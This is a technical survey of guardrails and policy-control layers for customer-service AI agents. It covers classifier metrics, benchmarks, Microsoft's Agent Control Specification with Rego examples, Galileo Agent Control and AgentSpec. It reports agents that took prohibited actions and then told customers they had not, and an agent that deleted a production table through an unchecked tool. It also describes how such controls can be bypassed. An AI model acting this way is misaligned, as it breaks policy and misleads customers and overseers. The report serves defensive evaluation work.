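Tests of guardrails report several measures. Recall is the share of violations that a check catches, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that it blocks, and precision is the share of its blocks that are correct. Many tests combine precision and recall into one score, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 is convenient for ranking products, but it depends on how common violations are in the test data, and they are usually far more common there than in a shop's real messages.

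### The arithmetic of rare violations

Take the earlier example of 10,000 replies, 1% of them with legal advice, and a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. If its recall is 90%, it catches 90 violations and misses 10, and its 198 false alarms bring its precision down to 90/288, or 31%. In general, if *p* is the share of messages that break the rule, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate:

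precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The same check scores very differently as violations become rarer:

| Share of messages that break the rule | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 83% | 0.87 |
| 1% | 31% | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.08 |

A check can score an F1 of 0.94 on a vendor's test with equal numbers of good and bad messages, yet two-thirds of the messages it blocks at the shop can be good ones, because bad messages are much rarer there. Recall and the false-alarm rate change less between the test and the shop, provided the shop's messages resemble those in the test.

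False alarms also add up across checks. If three independent checks each block 2% of harmless messages, a harmless message passes all three with probability 0.98³, or about 0.941. The shop then blocks about 5.9% of its harmless messages, or 582 of 9,900. The total is lower if the checks tend to misjudge the same messages.

A shop with two independent checks for the same rule could require both to flag a message before blocking it. That would cut the number of harmless messages blocked from 198 to about 4, but it would catch 81 violations instead of 90.

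### Validators and classifiers

Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index*, from February 2025, compares more than 20 products on six kinds of check. The best F1 scores were 0.93 for detecting off-topic content, 0.77 for made-up claims, 0.72 for toxic content, 0.67 for competitors' names and 0.65 for personal data. The sixth check covers attempts to trick the model. The topic check is the closest to the shop's ban on legal advice.

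In *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025), Guardrails AI ranked its own products alongside other companies' and recommended its own. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) points out that Guardrails AI's products are at the top of most categories. The delay figures also need care, because the table for made-up claims lists 4.27 milliseconds for a check that uses an LLM. This is implausibly fast, and the unit is probably seconds.

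BELLS-O is an independent test of 33 systems from 17 developers. Some are classifiers trained for moderation, and others are general LLMs with a prompt that asks whether a text is harmful. For replies, Waibl and colleagues used 1,000 harmful examples and 300 harmless ones, and ran the test five times. These five systems had the highest recall, with no statistically significant difference between the leader and the others:

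| System | Kind | Recall | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | General LLM | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Trained classifier | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s |
| GPT-5.2 | General LLM | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | General LLM | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 s |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Trained classifier | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 s |

False alarms matter more than recall here. Out of 9,900 harmless replies, Ministral would block about 683 and PolyGuard about 30. GPT-5.2 costs $0.95 per 1,000 replies, eleven times as much as Qwen3Guard, and takes more than eight times as long. The delays for the two classifiers exclude network time, so the difference in delay would be smaller if they ran on a remote server.

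Qwen3Guard's 0.0% is based on 300 harmless examples, so its true rate of blocking harmless replies could be as high as about 1%. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb that a test with no errors in *n* trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/*n*. At 1%, Qwen3Guard would block 99 out of 9,900 harmless replies. The rate on real messages could be higher still, because the researchers left out borderline cases.

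Test data can also favour a particular model. In an early run, Ministral's recall was 97%. The researchers suspected that it was recognising the style of another Mistral model, which had written some of the examples. After a different model paraphrased those examples, recall fell to 94%.

BELLS-O covers harmful subjects such as weapons, self-harm and fraud. A reply that predicts the outcome of a lawsuit over a blender breaks the shop's rule against legal advice but doesn't fall under these subjects, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a guardrail enforces that rule. The shop has to collect its own examples of legal advice, along with plenty of ordinary replies that mention returns, warranties and complaints.

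An evaluation should measure missed harmful content and wrongly flagged safe content separately. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a comparison of moderators, gpt-5.4-mini has a competitive overall score but leaves nearly a fifth of harmful content unflagged, while Llama-3.1-8B tends to flag everything. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports 73% precision and 69% recall for a pattern-based guardrail on deliberately difficult examples, and warns against treating these figures as rates for real traffic.

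Scores from different tests shouldn't be ranked together. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, part of Mozilla.ai's documentation for its guardrail library, treats two scores as comparable only if they come from the same dataset revision and the same set-up.

### Routers and messages that fit no route

A semantic router needs to recognise messages that fit none of its routes. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) tested this for Singapore's Government Technology Agency in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*. Each of their 17,201 test cases pairs a system prompt, such as one for a healthcare assistant, with a message that is either relevant to it or off-topic.

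| Method | Precision | Recall for off-topic messages |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between prompt and message | 97% | 42% |
| Nearest of six examples, by embedding | 94% | 63% |
| Embedding model trained for the task | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini as a separate classifier | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to refuse, no separate check | 94% | 97% |

The nearest-example method, which is the closest to a semantic router, missed 37% of the off-topic messages. An instruction in GPT-4o's prompt did much better. Six examples is very few, but a shop that has just set up a router may not have many more.

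The trained embedding model took 27 milliseconds per message on a modest graphics processor. Its score probably overstates its performance, because GPT-4o wrote both the training data and the test. Chua and colleagues report consistent results on messages written by other LLMs, but real customers may write differently.

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) tested models on a public dataset of 4,500 messages that each belong to one of 150 intents and 1,000 that belong to none. Claude Haiku 4.5, given only the list of intents, recognised 85.6% of the messages that belonged to none. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, recognised 58.1%.

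Those figures overstate Claude's overall performance. The F1 scores imply that Claude also rejected about 160 of the 4,500 legitimate messages, while RoBERTa rejected about 10. RoBERTa chose the right intent for 96.0% of the legitimate messages, compared with 89.2% for Claude. Across all 5,500 messages, both were about 89% accurate.

A classifier that compared sentence embeddings, the method tested that most resembles a semantic router, got 75.1% of the 5,500 test items right with the full training data and 64.2% with five examples per intent. The median delay was 981 milliseconds for Claude and 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa.

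*Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) reports the opposite result for a related problem, speech that a voice assistant picks up by accident. Six classifiers trained on embeddings all matched or beat the best LLM's F1 of 0.818. The classifiers took less than 14 milliseconds, compared with 184 to 1,661 milliseconds for the LLMs, though computing an embedding can add about 40 milliseconds.

Training probably explains much of the difference between these results. Embeddings work well when a classifier has learned from many labelled messages, and much less well when a router only measures a message's distance to a handful of examples.

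A shop can also combine the methods. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) describes a design in which a small classifier labels each message several times with random parts of its network switched off. If the labels vary too much, the program sends the message to an LLM. Most messages then get a fast answer, but a message that the classifier consistently mislabels never reaches the LLM.

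### CALM against a LangGraph assistant

In August 2024, Rasa, which sells CALM, compared it with LangGraph by rebuilding an airline assistant from a LangGraph tutorial. Both versions used GPT-4. The assistant can change flights and book cars, hotels and excursions. According to *CALM Reimplementation of LangGraph's customer service bot*, the published code for the comparison, the test conversations include simple requests, corrections, changes of subject, cancellations and several tasks in a row.

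| Mean per customer message | CALM | LangGraph assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.04 | $0.10 |
| Delay | 2.08 s | 7.4 s |
| Cost when customers change their minds | $0.04 | $0.18 |
| Delay when customers change their minds | 1.72 s | 10.1 s |

The 77.8% in the title of Rasa's announcement, *Cut AI Assistant Costs by 77.8% with Business Logic-Enhanced LLMs* (2024), is the saving for customers who change their minds. The saving across all the tests was 60%. A month later, Rasa's *Enterprise-Ready AI to Boost Customer Engagement* (2024) put "78%" next to the figures of $0.04 and $0.10, which give a saving of 60%. A comparison page that Rasa last reviewed in July 2026 still cites 77.8%, although it discloses the company's commercial interest.

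There is much less evidence on accuracy. Rasa held five conversations with the LangGraph assistant and found only one free of problems. In others, the assistant booked the wrong flight or offered a hotel stay with a check-out date before its check-in date. These are serious mistakes, but one success in five conversations is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 4% to 62%. The CALM assistant passed all the tests Rasa wrote to check that it followed the intended steps.

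The result also depends on which LangGraph assistant Rasa tested. Rasa used the tutorial's, in which the LLM handles the conversation and much of the business logic. LangGraph developers can also fix the steps with edges, as in the refund graph, but Rasa didn't test an assistant built that way. The comparison supports putting business logic in code, which both products allow.

### Steps in a program and steps in a prompt

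*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) isolates this question better by giving the same models the same procedures in two ways. Its benchmark, JourneyBench, has 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecoms. One agent has the whole procedure in its prompt, with every tool available. The other receives one step at a time, with only the tools for that step. After each tool call, a program checks a condition such as `riskLevel == 'acceptable'` and selects the next step.

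A conversation scores zero if the agent leaves out a tool call, adds an extra one or makes the calls in the wrong order. Otherwise, its score is the share of tool arguments that are correct.

| Model | Whole procedure in the prompt | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.564 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.437 | 0.649 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.253 | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.252 | 0.330 |

GPT-4o mini, given its steps by the program, scored higher than the larger GPT-4o working from a prompt. Almost all of the program's advantage for GPT-4o came from conversations in which something went wrong. When the customer supplied every detail and every tool worked, GPT-4o scored 0.871 with the prompt and 0.873 with the program, so a demonstration in which everything works would not show the difference. When a tool failed, GPT-4o scored 0.511 with the prompt and 0.857 with the program. When the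 customer left out a detail, it scored 0.309 with the prompt and 0.530 with the program.

Balaji and colleagues work for Observe.AI, which uses the step-by-step design in its own products. They built their own framework but note that LangGraph could support similar agents. All four models are old.

Kang and colleagues' tests of PolicyGuide, which use GPT 5.4, add a newer model and a comparison with action guards. In 24 of their 50 airline tasks, the agent must avoid a forbidden change. In the other 26, it must make a permitted one. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded:

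| Arrangement | Forbidden changes | Permitted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| Fixed code checks each action | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| An LLM checks each action | 100% | 44.2% |
| An LLM tracks the agent's progress through the steps | 97.9% | 58.7% |

The fixed checks prevented most of the remaining violations, but the agent completed only half as many permitted changes. These particular rules or the agent's response to a block may have caused the drop, so it may not occur with other fixed checks. A shop that adds a fixed check should count the legitimate refunds that still go through, as well as the violations it blocks.

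Kang and colleagues also tried putting the chart of steps in the agent's own prompt, without a separate component to track progress. On 40 retail tasks, the share of tasks the agent completed on all four attempts fell from 57.5% to 35%. With the separate component, it rose to 72.5%.

GPT-5.4 can do better than these baselines. It completed 38.4% of telecom attempts without help in this study, but LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects published results, lists 98.9% for GPT-5.4 and 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark. Such a large gap suggests that the model's settings or the test set-up differed. A stronger baseline would leave less room for a guide to help.

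### Policy-following by models in 2026

High task-completion scores can hide skipped steps. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks from regulated customer service, such as disputing a bank payment. An agent could file the dispute correctly and still fail for not telling the customer where to send a required written confirmation. Of the 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right outcome, but only 13.8% did so while following the required process.

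| Model | Right outcome | Right outcome and process |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% |

None of these is a leading model of December 2026. The scores also depend heavily on the scoring rules. Normally, the agent can only draft an action, and a program submits it after the customer confirms. When GPT-5.4 could submit actions itself, its combined score fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. When the researchers removed the checks on submission itself from the scoring, the score rose to 18.3%, which was not significantly different from the original 20.8%. Program-controlled submission enforced the confirmation step but didn't make the agent noticeably better at the rest of the process.

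*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four models in a simulated bank, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, all of which a bank could run on its own computers. Each model faced 156 cases in five arrangements, and was scored on the record of executed actions, without an LLM judge. The models followed policy far more often in some arrangements than in others.

| Arrangement | Cases handled correctly |
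|---|---|
| Program looks up the facts, model makes one decision | 90.5% |
| Agent loop with the policy in the prompt | 88.8% |
| Agent loop that must search for the policy | 87.3% |
| Agent loop with a long customer history | 88.5% |
| Agent loop with a second copy of the model as reviewer | 92.1% |

The reviewer cut violations from 9.6% of cases to 6.4% without increasing wrongful refusals, though it used about 1.8 times as many input tokens. For fee refunds, which had a limit much like the shop's, it raised the share of correct cases from 88% to 96%.

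The reviewer didn't help with the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan. The agent loop got only about two-thirds of those cases right with or without it, probably because both copies of the model made the same mistake in counting days. Ordinary code can subtract two dates reliably, but none of the five arrangements had code to enforce the limit.

Huyut also found that in 26% of violations, the agent took the prohibited action and then told the customer it had not. An employee reading only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal, so a shop testing a refund assistant has to check the payment records too.

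### Disagreement about what counts as compliance

The record of an agent's actions often isn't enough to settle whether it followed policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that human annotators agreed on policy compliance only 65% to 74% of the time. Automatic evaluators, including LLM judges, matched the human labels less often than a rule that labeled every case "compliant". The paper suggests turning each policy clause into a separate condition to check against the record, and marking the clauses that need interpretation.

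CXBench relies on an LLM judge for part of its process score. The judge matched one expert's assessment of 120 runs 88% of the time, but when it passed a run's process, the expert agreed only about 70% of the time. The experts who helped develop the judge were software engineers, although the rules came from regulations.

Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a widely used benchmark have known problems, such as incorrect answers or contradictory policies. Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which excludes the faulty tasks, lists policy-compliance scores from 0.78 to 0.99 for agents that completed between 45% and 83% of tasks. An agent can therefore follow nearly every rule and still fail to do what many customers asked.

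### No shared test of the four tools

We found no test that compared Guardrails AI, a semantic router, LangGraph and Rasa on the same task. The closest is by Kang and colleagues, who tested action checks and workflow guides on the same airline requests. However, they used research systems and did not test a semantic router or a check on the wording of replies.

The separate results can't fill this gap because a validator's F1 on toxic text, a router's recall on off-topic messages and an agent's score on loan applications measure performance on different tasks, with different models and data. Adding a validator to a Rasa flow might also help more or less than either tool's score suggests, since the flow already prevents some of the mistakes the validator would catch.

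A fair test would use the same model and the same refund requests, most of them ordinary, for every version of the assistant. It would count wrongful payments, legitimate refunds that never arrived, and replies containing card numbers or legal advice, and measure how long each customer waited. Some versions would need to combine tools, because no single tool covers all four of the shop's rules.

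## Control layers separate from the framework, 2026

In a shop that combines several tools, the $200 limit may be a range in a Guardrails AI validator, a branch in a Rasa flow and a `when` condition in LangChain middleware. To raise the limit to $250, someone has to find, change and test every copy, then release each application again. An auditor checking the current limit has to read Python, YAML and perhaps a prompt.

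Sheth complains in *Announcing Agent Control* that one policy change at a company with fifty agents becomes fifty engineering tickets. This is partly a sales pitch, since Sheth co-founded Galileo, which sells tools for testing and monitoring agents. But LangChain middleware doesn't run in a Rasa assistant, so a check written for one has to be rewritten for the other.

Policy engines already keep rules outside applications. Two common languages for writing these rules are Rego, which Open Policy Agent (OPA) runs, and Cedar. The rules can determine, for example, whether an account may read a file. Microsoft points out that these engines have no model of an agent loop, so each developer still has to decide when to query the engine, which facts to send and how to act on the result. The right decision may also depend on what the agent has done so far. In Microsoft's example, a Slack credential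 is safe for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

### Who writes the rule and who carries it out

A control layer splits a guardrail into separate jobs. For the $200 refund limit, a compliance officer writes the rule, an engine checks each proposed refund against it, and the program that runs the assistant issues or withholds the refund. Microsoft calls this program the host.

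The officer can then change the limit without knowing which framework the assistant uses, and developers don't have to rewrite the rule when they change frameworks. However, the engine can't stop anything itself, so the host has to request a verdict and enforce it.

### The Agent Control Specification

Microsoft's version of this design is the Agent Control Specification (ACS), which Crumm (2026), in *Introducing Agent Control Specification*, presented on June 2. It is still in public preview, so details may change. ACS has a format for rules and an engine that evaluates them. The developer writes a file called a manifest, which names the policies and assigns them to any of eight enforcement points:

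| Point | When the host calls the engine | Possible use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before a session starts | Refuse to start an assistant that has a shell tool |
| `input` | After the program assembles the user's input | Mask the customer's card number |
| `pre_model_call` | Before the model receives the prompt | Look for instructions hidden in product reviews |
| `post_model_call` | After the model responds, before the host acts | Deny a response that requests two refunds at once |
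| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | Compare the refund with $200 |
| `post_tool_call` | After a tool returns its result | Mask the card number in the order record |
| `output` | Before the final reply goes out | Block a prediction about a lawsuit |
| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | Record how many refunds the session paid |

Most of these points have a counterpart among LangChain's hooks, but the same manifest can also serve agents built with other frameworks and in other programming languages.

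### What a policy receives

At each point, the host sends the engine a snapshot, a structured record of the facts the policy may need. The engine turns it into an input with the same fields for every framework:

- `intervention_point` names the enforcement point, such as `pre_tool_call`.
- `policy_target` is the item under judgement, such as a tool's arguments or the final reply.
- `snapshot` contains everything the host sent.
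- `annotations` holds evidence that the engine collected before running the policy.
- `tool` gives the tool's name and any security labels from the manifest, if the check concerns a tool.

The evidence can come from a trained classifier, an LLM or an outside service. To enforce the ban on legal advice, a classifier could score each reply at the `output` point, and the policy could deny any reply that scores above 0.5.

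Microsoft describes the engine as deterministic: the same manifest, snapshot and classifier results produce the same verdict, according to the engine's documentation, *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*. The verdict can still change if an LLM judge scores the same reply at 0.4 one day and 0.6 another.

### Verdicts and failures

The engine returns one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | What the host has to do |
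|---|---|
| `allow` | Continue |
| `warn` | Continue, and record or show a warning |
| `deny` | Block the action |
| `escalate` | Send the action to an approval system, or block it if there is none |
| `transform` | Use the changed version that comes with the verdict, such as a reply with the card number masked |

When ACS fails closed, the denial reason starts with `runtime_error:`. Policies aren't allowed to use this prefix, so the shop can tell an outage from a refused refund. Failing closed can be inconvenient at the `output` point, because if the classifier for legal advice stops working, the assistant can't send harmless replies either.

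By default, the engine's logs leave out tool arguments and the model's output. This keeps card numbers out of the logs, but an employee who wants to know how much the assistant tried to refund has to look elsewhere.

### The e-mail example

Microsoft demonstrates ACS with an agent that may not send e-mail outside the company. Suppose the model proposes a message to an external address:

1. The host pauses before running `send_email` and sends the engine the tool's name and arguments.
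2. The manifest assigns a policy to `pre_tool_call` and identifies the arguments as the policy target. It also lists `send_email` with the clearance `internal`.
3. The engine builds the standard input and runs the policy, which is written in Rego. The policy finds that the recipient is external and returns `deny`.
4. The host receives the verdict and doesn't send the message.

A Python host and a Node.js host get the same verdict from the same manifest, because both load the same compiled engine.

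### The same example with a $200 refund

The shop can keep the structure of that manifest and change the names:

```yaml
agent_control_specification_version: "0.3.1-beta"
metadata:
  name: refund-agent
tools:
  find_order:
    type: Tool
    id: find_order
  issue_refund:
    type: Tool
    id: issue_refund
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    policy:
      id: refund_policy
    tool_name_from: "$.tool_call.name"
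    policy_target_kind: tool_args
    policy_target: "$.tool_call.args"
policies:
  refund_policy:
    query: data.refund_agent.verdict
    type: rego
    bundle: ./policy
```

The policy itself goes in a separate Rego file:

```rego
package refund_agent

default verdict := {"decision": "deny"}

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if input.tool.name == "find_order"

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
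    refund_to_owner
    total <= 200
}

verdict := {"decision": "escalate"} if {
    refund_to_owner
    total > 200
}

refund_to_owner if {
    input.tool.name == "issue_refund"
    input.snapshot.is_owner == true
    input.policy_target.value.amount > 0
}

total := input.policy_target.value.amount + input.snapshot.refunded_before
```

The policy runs before every tool call, so without the first `allow` rule, the default would block order lookups along with everything else.

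Before paying for the blender, the host asks for a verdict:

```python
snapshot = {
    "is_owner": True,
    "refunded_before": 0,
    "tool_call": {
        "name": "issue_refund",
        "args": {"order": "58213", "amount": 340},
        "id": "t1",
    },
}
result = await control.evaluate_intervention_point(
    InterventionPoint.PRE_TOOL_CALL, snapshot
)
```

The verdict is `escalate`, and the host puts the refund in an employee's queue. Other requests would go as follows:

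| Proposed refund | Rest of the snapshot | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | Customer owns the order, no earlier refunds | `allow` |
| $170 | Customer owns the order, $170 already refunded | `escalate` |
| $150 | Order belongs to someone else | `deny` |
| $150 | Host left out the earlier refunds | `deny` |

The result in the last row depends on how the shop wrote the policy. Rego can't calculate `total` when a number is missing, so neither refund rule applies and the policy returns its default. If the default were `allow`, a host that failed to send the earlier refunds would be allowed to pay.

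### An engine without a memory

Between calls, ACS stores nothing that could affect a later verdict. It catches the second refund of $170 only because the host looked up the first one and put it in the snapshot. It can't confirm that `is_owner` is true, so, as in the Rasa flow, the host has to take that value from the shop's records, not from the model.

If an employee approves the $340 refund and the host submits the call again, the policy above will escalate it again because nothing in its input has changed. The shop has to add the approval to the snapshot and write a rule that accepts it only for that order and amount.

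A check on the refund total can also fail when requests overlap. If the assistant handles two requests for $170 at the same time, both snapshots may show no earlier refunds, in which case both payments will pass. The payment system has to prevent this, for example by locking the order while it processes a refund.

Solving the Slack problem also depends on the host. ACS lets a developer label data by sensitivity and give each tool a clearance. A policy can then compare the two and deny a message that would carry confidential data to a public channel. But the host has to track which labelled data the agent has read and include the labels in every snapshot.

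The design also lets a company run many copies of the engine without synchronising them, and lets a developer reproduce a disputed verdict from a saved snapshot if the classifier results were saved too.

### The Agent Governance Toolkit

ACS is part of a larger open-source project, which Microsoft announced on April 2, 2026, in *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*. The toolkit's seven packages include a policy engine and others that provide cryptographic identities for agents, an emergency switch for shutting an agent down, and checks on plugins. Microsoft plans to make ACS the toolkit's policy layer in version 5.0.

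The toolkit's existing engine reads rules from YAML, Rego or Cedar files. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, the documentation for its integration with another agent framework, Strands Agents, gives a YAML example in which one rule allows `search` and `read_file` and another denies `delete_file`. The program loads such files when it starts and checks each action against them before the action runs.

The toolkit connects to the agent through the framework's existing extension points, such as LangChain's callbacks, so a team can add it without rewriting the agent. In the simplest setup, the engine runs in the agent's own process, where a malicious package could bypass it just as it could bypass LangChain middleware.

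### Galileo's Agent Control

Galileo released Agent Control in March 2026. It keeps the rules on a server instead of in files beside the agent. A developer marks a function with a single line, `@control()`, and the program requests a decision when the function runs. A compliance officer can change a rule, and every agent will follow the new version from its next request, without a new release. A mistake in the rule spreads just as quickly, so a team would want to test a change on one assistant first.

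Agent Control also supports Strands Agents, which describes a rule as having four parts. The scope determines when the rule runs, and the selector picks the data to inspect. The evaluator tests that data, for instance with a text pattern or a model. If the test matches, the action is to deny, steer, warn, log or allow.

Steering sends the model an explanation and has it try again, much like a reask in Guardrails AI. In the framework's demonstration, a bank's agent drafts an e-mail that contains the account number 123456789012 and a balance of $45,234.56. A steering rule sends back an instruction to mask the number and round the amount, and the next draft has "\*\*\*\*9012" and "approximately $45K". Before the e-mail goes out, two more rules check the tool call for passwords and internal data, and would block the call if they found any.

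None of the five decisions sends an action to a person. The shop could deny the $340 refund, which raises an error, and have its program catch the error and put the refund in the queue. Steering would be a poor choice because a model given the limit may propose $200 instead.

Sheth's main example of a failed guardrail is an agent that deleted a table from a company's production database. The team checked the agent's SQL for the words "DROP TABLE", but the agent used a different tool. Moving that check to a server wouldn't have helped unless someone had also put a control on the other tool. *guardscope* (2026), a November study that measured the coverage of such controls, found that a control can check only the actions that pass through it.

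### AgentSpec

Researchers had worked on separate rules for agent actions before these products appeared. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language in which each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and a response. Their example is a bank transfer:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
  !is_to_family_member
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent proposes a transfer to someone outside the family, AgentSpec pauses and asks the user to confirm it. The other general responses are to stop, run a prescribed action, or have the LLM reconsider. AgentSpec responds only if all of a rule's conditions hold.

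A shop would need to change `user_inspection`, because the user is the customer who wants the refund. A condition can examine the agent's whole run so far as well as the proposed action, so it could catch two $170 refunds in the same run without a host having to add them up. It could not catch a second refund in a new conversation.

Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec on LangChain, also connected it to a self-driving system, and tested it on three kinds of agent. AgentSpec checks rules before an action, after the action's result arrives, and when the agent finishes.

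The first agent wrote and ran code in response to 750 risky instructions. The researchers report that AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of unsafe executions, but in their detailed results, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which inspection showed that the agent's code didn't contain the fault the rules were meant to detect. The researchers also judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

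The second agent controlled a simulated robot. Without the rules, it carried out dangerous instructions in nine of ten categories, including 79% of the instructions that risked dropping or breaking something. With the rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the third test, a simulated car obeyed the law in all eight scenarios. But the researchers had written or adapted the rules for these particular risks, so the results are stronger evidence that the language can express such rules than that a development team's first attempt would cover every case.

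They also asked OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, to write the rules. Those rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some were too narrow, such as one that protected only the files named in its examples. A rule meant to prevent damage from spilled liquids was too broad: it banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant. Newer models may do better, but a shop should still test generated rules on legitimate refunds as well as forbidden ones.

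### The delay a control layer adds

All the available speed figures come from the people who built the systems. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) timed the Agent Governance Toolkit on one Windows computer. Shaw's *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) timed Oathpost, Shaw's own control layer, on a laptop.

| System | What the figure covers | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | Policy rules only | 0.009 ms |
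| Agent Governance Toolkit | Policy, trust and privilege checks, plus an audit record | 0.069 ms |
| AgentSpec | Checking a rule's conditions, robot agent | 1.1 ms |
| AgentSpec | Checking a rule's conditions, code agent | 2.8 ms |
| Oathpost | Full decision, requested from the agent's own code | 39.5 ms |
| Oathpost | Full decision, requested by a gateway in front of an MCP server | 91.8 ms |

The AgentSpec figures are means and the others are medians. Oathpost's fastest route takes more than 500 times as long as the toolkit's full set of checks, but the two tests measured different things. Microsoft ran everything in one process with no network or disk access, while Oathpost sends each request to a separate service, which evaluates the policy with two engines and writes an audit record before it responds.

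A separate service adds delay, but it makes decisions more consistent because it can decide for several kinds of agent. Shaw compared decisions requested from the agent's own code with those requested at three other places. The decisions and reasons were the same in 1,865 comparisons.

Microsoft's advertised delay of under 0.1 milliseconds covers only the policy rules. With the other checks included, the slowest 1% of actions in Microsoft's own test took at least 0.42 milliseconds. The test predates ACS by two months and includes no classifiers.

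None of these delays would bother a customer, because Microsoft estimates that a single model call usually takes between 200 and 2,000 milliseconds. But if the policy on legal advice has to wait for an LLM judge, it may add a second to every reply.

### What a model says and what an agent does

Microsoft's *Competitive Comparison* says that the company's toolkit governs agent actions, while older guardrails such as Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails guard LLM outputs. It recommends using these guardrails alongside the toolkit.

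This is a fair description of how most developers use Guardrails AI, which checks whatever text or data the program gives it. But if the developer writes the code, it can also check an action, as in the earlier range check on the refund's arguments.

Microsoft's claim that tool calls aren't covered is less accurate for NeMo Guardrails, whose execution rails run before and after a tool. Microsoft based its comparison on the products' documentation in early 2026, and NeMo's built-in check on proposed tool calls may be newer. That check is unavailable on the default engine, so Microsoft's description could still be true of some applications.

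Microsoft's ACS specification also covers what a model says. It has an `output` point for the final reply and can use a classifier to judge that reply.

On the same page, Microsoft scores each product against OWASP's list of ten risks for agents, giving its own toolkit ten out of ten, NeMo Guardrails about two and Guardrails AI about one. A point means that the toolkit has some component for a risk, not that it removes the risk, and the competitors' scores are Microsoft's estimates. The comparison is more convincing on specific features. The toolkit has agent identities, privilege levels and an emergency stop, and Microsoft says neither of the other two products provides them.

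For the shop, it matters more which facts a check receives and whether it runs before a reply or payment goes through. Timing matters because the shop can't take back a payment or a reply that repeats a card number.

### The gaps Microsoft lists

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit's limits more openly than the comparison page does. The toolkit checks each action separately and doesn't recognise a harmful sequence of permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to read the customer database and post to Slack can post the customer list to a public channel. The toolkit also doesn't check whether retrieved documents are accurate or whether the agent should have seen them. The labels in ACS could help prevent the Slack leak if the host supplies them.

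The audit log records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not the result. A refund that the payment service rejected can still appear as allowed. An employee answering a customer who never received the $340 would have to check the payment records.

The toolkit also does not withdraw passwords and access tokens when an agent moves to another task. If an agent gets access to e-mail for one request, an attacker who takes control of the agent during the next request may be able to use that access. Microsoft recommends credentials that expire quickly.

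The toolkit denies an action when a policy check fails with an error, but it allows every action if the developer forgets to load any policies. This gap is easy to overlook, and Microsoft warns that a dashboard may still show such an agent as "governed". Strict mode closes the gap by denying any action that no rule permits. The shop should turn it on and then attempt a $340 refund to confirm that the payment is blocked.

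## Where a control layer can be attached to each tool

A control layer can approve or block a refund only if the program calls it before issuing the refund. The tools differ in where a developer can add that call and what information it can include.

| Place | What the layer receives | What it can stop | What it misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI validator | A text or a tool's arguments, with metadata | Whatever the program passes to the Guard | Everything else | Proposal |
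| Semantic router | The message, its route and its score | The message, before a model receives it | Replies and tool calls | Proposal |
| LangChain's `wrap_tool_call` | The call, the agent's state and the login | Any tool the application runs | Replies, and tools on the provider's servers | Existing |
| LangGraph node | The graph's state | The next step | Actions inside other nodes | Proposal |
| LangGraph tool wrapper | The call and the state | Calls that go through the tool node | Functions that other nodes call directly | Existing |
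| Rasa action server | The action and the conversation record | Custom actions | Replies and MCP tools | Proposal |
| Rasa's MCP servers | Tool names, arguments and results | MCP tool calls | Most of the conversation | Proposal, using an existing gateway |
| Rasa command generator | The LLM's commands | Starting a flow or filling a slot | What the flow does next | Proposal |

The proposals combine documented features of each product, so a developer would have to write and test the connection.

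### Validators and routers as evidence

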